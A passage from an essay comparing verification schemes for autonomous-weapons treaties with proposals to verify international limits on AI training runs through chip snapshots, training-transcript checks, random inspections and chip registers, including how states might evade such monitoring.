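4. For each hash, the owner must produce a matching transcript inside a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. A program there reruns short stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved versions.
5. If the transcript passes, the program checks it against the treaty's rules. These might limit the total amount of computation, forbid some kinds of data or set a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities.

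The snapshots have to come at random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one.

This scheme can establish more than a sealed video can. A state could have staged the video, and inspectors can't rerun an attack to check whether an officer really ordered it. Training is a calculation, so inspectors can repeat part of it and check whether it leads to the weights that the chip recorded.

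Repeating the calculation is an imperfect test, though. Small variations in the hardware make two identical runs gradually drift apart, so the program can look only for an approximate match. Other researchers have also constructed false transcripts that passed the original proof-of-learning test. Shavit's version must withstand a stronger opponent, a government that knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training. Shavit left a provably secure method to future research.

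A possible defence is to make the owner seal the data and settings before training begins. The owner can't know then which weights the random snapshots will capture, and so can't design a false transcript to fit them. The method is harder to apply to a model that learns by trial and error, because it generates much of its training data during the run.

### The other shared ideas

| Idea | Autonomous weapons | Training runs |
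|---|---|---|
| Check conduct instead of capability | Did a person order this attack? | What did these chips compute? |
| Seal now, reveal later | Hash of the operator's video and commands | Hash of the weights in a chip's memory |
| Leave secrets with their owner | The state keeps the recordings | The developer keeps the model, data and settings |
| Use devices that both sides can examine | The glass box | Security hardware with a published design, or monitors attached to the chips |
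| Make random and challenge checks | Attacks picked at random or after a complaint | Chips picked at random, or a visit to a suspicious site |

The reason for checking conduct is nearly the same in both fields. A drone under human command may look just like an autonomous one, and Shavit points out that the same chips can produce a useful model or a criminal one, depending on the code and data. But in the AI version, the trusted cluster can also test the finished model's capabilities. Gubrud and Altmann had no way to examine a targeting program without showing it to inspectors. In principle, a trusted cluster could run such a program on simulated targets and report only the result. That might answer the secrecy objection, but the army could still load a different program afterward.

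The AI proposals also protect secrets more thoroughly. In the weapons scheme, an investigator must eventually watch at least part of a disputed video. Baker and colleagues suggest that a compliance test could report just "yes" or "no", with more detail only if the result was ambiguous. They warn that even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some of the training data. But both governments would have to trust the computers running the test, and each would suspect the other of having tampered with them.

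Recording equipment has a similar problem, since the chips sit in the owner's building between inspections. Shavit accepts that somebody with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its protections, but expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that inspectors could find. The chip's manufacturer might also build in a secret way for its own government to turn the recording off. Published designs, such as Google's OpenTitan, would make that harder.

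Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device that don't require the chip itself to be trustworthy. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure things such as electrical power. Both governments would vet the devices before installing them. These seem closer to the glass box than Shavit's firmware does, because they sit beside the equipment and some versions would work with chips already in use. They are also more likely to survive than a glass box on a drone, which may be destroyed when the drone hits its target.

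Firmware that monitors a chip's activity has one commercial precedent. Wasil and colleagues cite Nvidia graphics cards that could detect when their owners were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia used this to slow down mining, but people had defeated the restriction by May 2022, according to a PCWorld article that Baker and colleagues cite. A government would have far more resources than cryptocurrency miners, though it would also have to hide its tampering from inspectors.

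### How many chips to inspect

The arithmetic of random checks carries over almost unchanged. Let *q* be the share of an owner's chips that took part in a forbidden run, *w* the chance that such a chip recorded at least one incriminating snapshot, and *n* the number of chips inspected. A slightly simplified version of Shavit's formula gives the chance of finding evidence as

```
P = 1 - (1 - q × w)^n
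```

Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. Over 30 days, *w* is then 1 − e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 95%. The table shows how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run. It uses Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit. A dash means the owner has too few chips to finish the run within a year.

| Training run | Chips needed for a one-year run | Owner has 1,000 chips | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
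|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM (2022) | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model with 1 trillion weights | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Projected model with 10 trillion weights | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

Large training runs are much easier to catch because they use so many chips. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations anywhere in the world, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

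Sampling chips also avoids a weakness in the weapons scheme, where random checks can never cover an attack that left no record. Shavit would have inspectors pick chips from a register that starts at the factory. If an owner hid a registered chip, inspectors would eventually ask for it and the owner would have to explain where it was.

Shavit also admits that there was no straightforward way to distinguish training from climate modeling and other legitimate work that uses the same chips. Some chips would therefore have to remain exempt until researchers found one, and a state might try to use the exempt chips for a forbidden training run.

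### What depends on size

A register of chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the fast memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because satellites can reliably detect those that draw more than ten megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100 chips.

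Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI located data centres holding just 15% of the total, but it used public information and looked only for large centres. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips had no known owner. States can also hide a great deal from inspectors. In 1991, nuclear inspectors discovered that Iraq had been working on a bomb in buildings next to the sites they were visiting.

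Inspectors could count almost nothing on a small armed drone. The drone runs on a battery, and its computer may be a cheap board that hobbyists also buy. Training its vision program may not take many chips either. Shavit leaves small models out of the scheme and lists vision models for "autonomous terrorism drones" among the harms the scheme could not prevent. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. The methods developed for general AI would therefore miss many of the weapons that Gubrud and Altmann wanted to control.

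They might help with weapons that use very large models. Baker suggests that states might want, for example, to require that large models in autonomous weapons be trained to reduce unintended behaviour. Inspectors could look for that training in a training transcript. They would still not know who had ordered a particular attack, so such a rule could add to sealed engagement records but not replace them.

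The advantage of size may not last, because developers may find ways to train dangerous models with fewer chips. A treaty would then have to cover smaller sites, which look like ordinary buildings and employ few potential whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of known ones does. According to Baker and colleagues, 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s, so a treaty that covered tens of chips would also have to monitor how people use gaming computers. Inspectors would then face much the same problem as those looking for an autonomous mode in a cheap drone.

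### No moment of decision

Gubrud and Altmann could build their scheme around one event, an operator's order to attack. A training run has no equivalent, because once it starts, the chips adjust the weights repeatedly without a person approving each change. The model may acquire a dangerous ability that nobody chose to give it.

In proposed agreements on general AI, the closest equivalent to an operator's order to attack is official permission to start a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four would require an authority to approve some training runs beforehand. But that approval covers months of computation with an uncertain result, while an operator's order covers one attack on a chosen target. A signed permit would show that a regulator had allowed the run, but it would be little evidence that anyone understood what the model would become.

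The standard of meaningful human control has no real counterpart in the proposals on AI training runs. This makes inspection easier in one respect, because inspectors need to establish only what the chips computed, not what anyone was thinking. An officer who approved every target within a second would comply with the weapons scheme while defeating its purpose, but a developer who approved a forbidden run without reading the plan would still leave evidence of the run.

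Because a training run takes longer than an attack, inspectors could catch a violation before it was complete. They could set the threshold for an alert at a fraction of the forbidden training size, which fits Nitze's demand for a warning in time to respond. If they are late, the finished model may already be on other computers. Shavit notes that people can copy a model's weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware.

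*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how long that warning would last if two rivals agreed to pause the development of the most advanced AI. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed work would catch up with the frozen frontier faster and leave the other less time to respond. In one example, the agreement can hold through month 18.9. The exact figure depends on Gan's assumptions, but it seems right that a verification system that was fast enough when states signed the agreement might be too slow two years later, unless they also limited the growth in chips.

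### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

By 2026, the proposals for general AI outnumbered those for autonomous weapons and were more detailed than any of them. Of the eight general AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections, and four include cryptographic proof of what a training run did. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)* goes beyond chips and examines how governments could verify limits on research, since better algorithms also make AI more capable.

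The engineering is much less advanced. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies had "yet to be built or stress-tested". They expected the on-chip and off-chip methods to be open to evasion until researchers made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could start sooner because they need no new equipment. Their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

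Some parts of a verification scheme have been partly tested. Baker and colleagues cite an experiment in which Choi and others demonstrated a way to check training transcripts, and Epoch AI's search showed how much outsiders can find without a government's help. As of December 2026, however, no states appear to have tried a complete scheme on each other's data centres or agreed on a limit for training runs that such a scheme could enforce.

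Even a working verification scheme would not establish whether a model was dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* contrasts AI with nuclear arms control, where trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. There is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from an AI system before it happens. Inspectors might prove that a developer stayed below a limit on computation, but the model could still turn out to be harmful.

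Political will is as large a problem for agreements on general AI as it was in Geneva. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that leaders are committed to cooperating, in order to concentrate on the methods. Shavit suggested that even without a treaty, companies could publish hashes of the transcripts of their large training runs, help each other check them, and practise chip inspections with governments and non-profit organisations. As with Altmann's idea of voluntary sealed recordings, these steps would test the equipment and support an honest company's account of a particular run, but they could not show that the company had declared every run.
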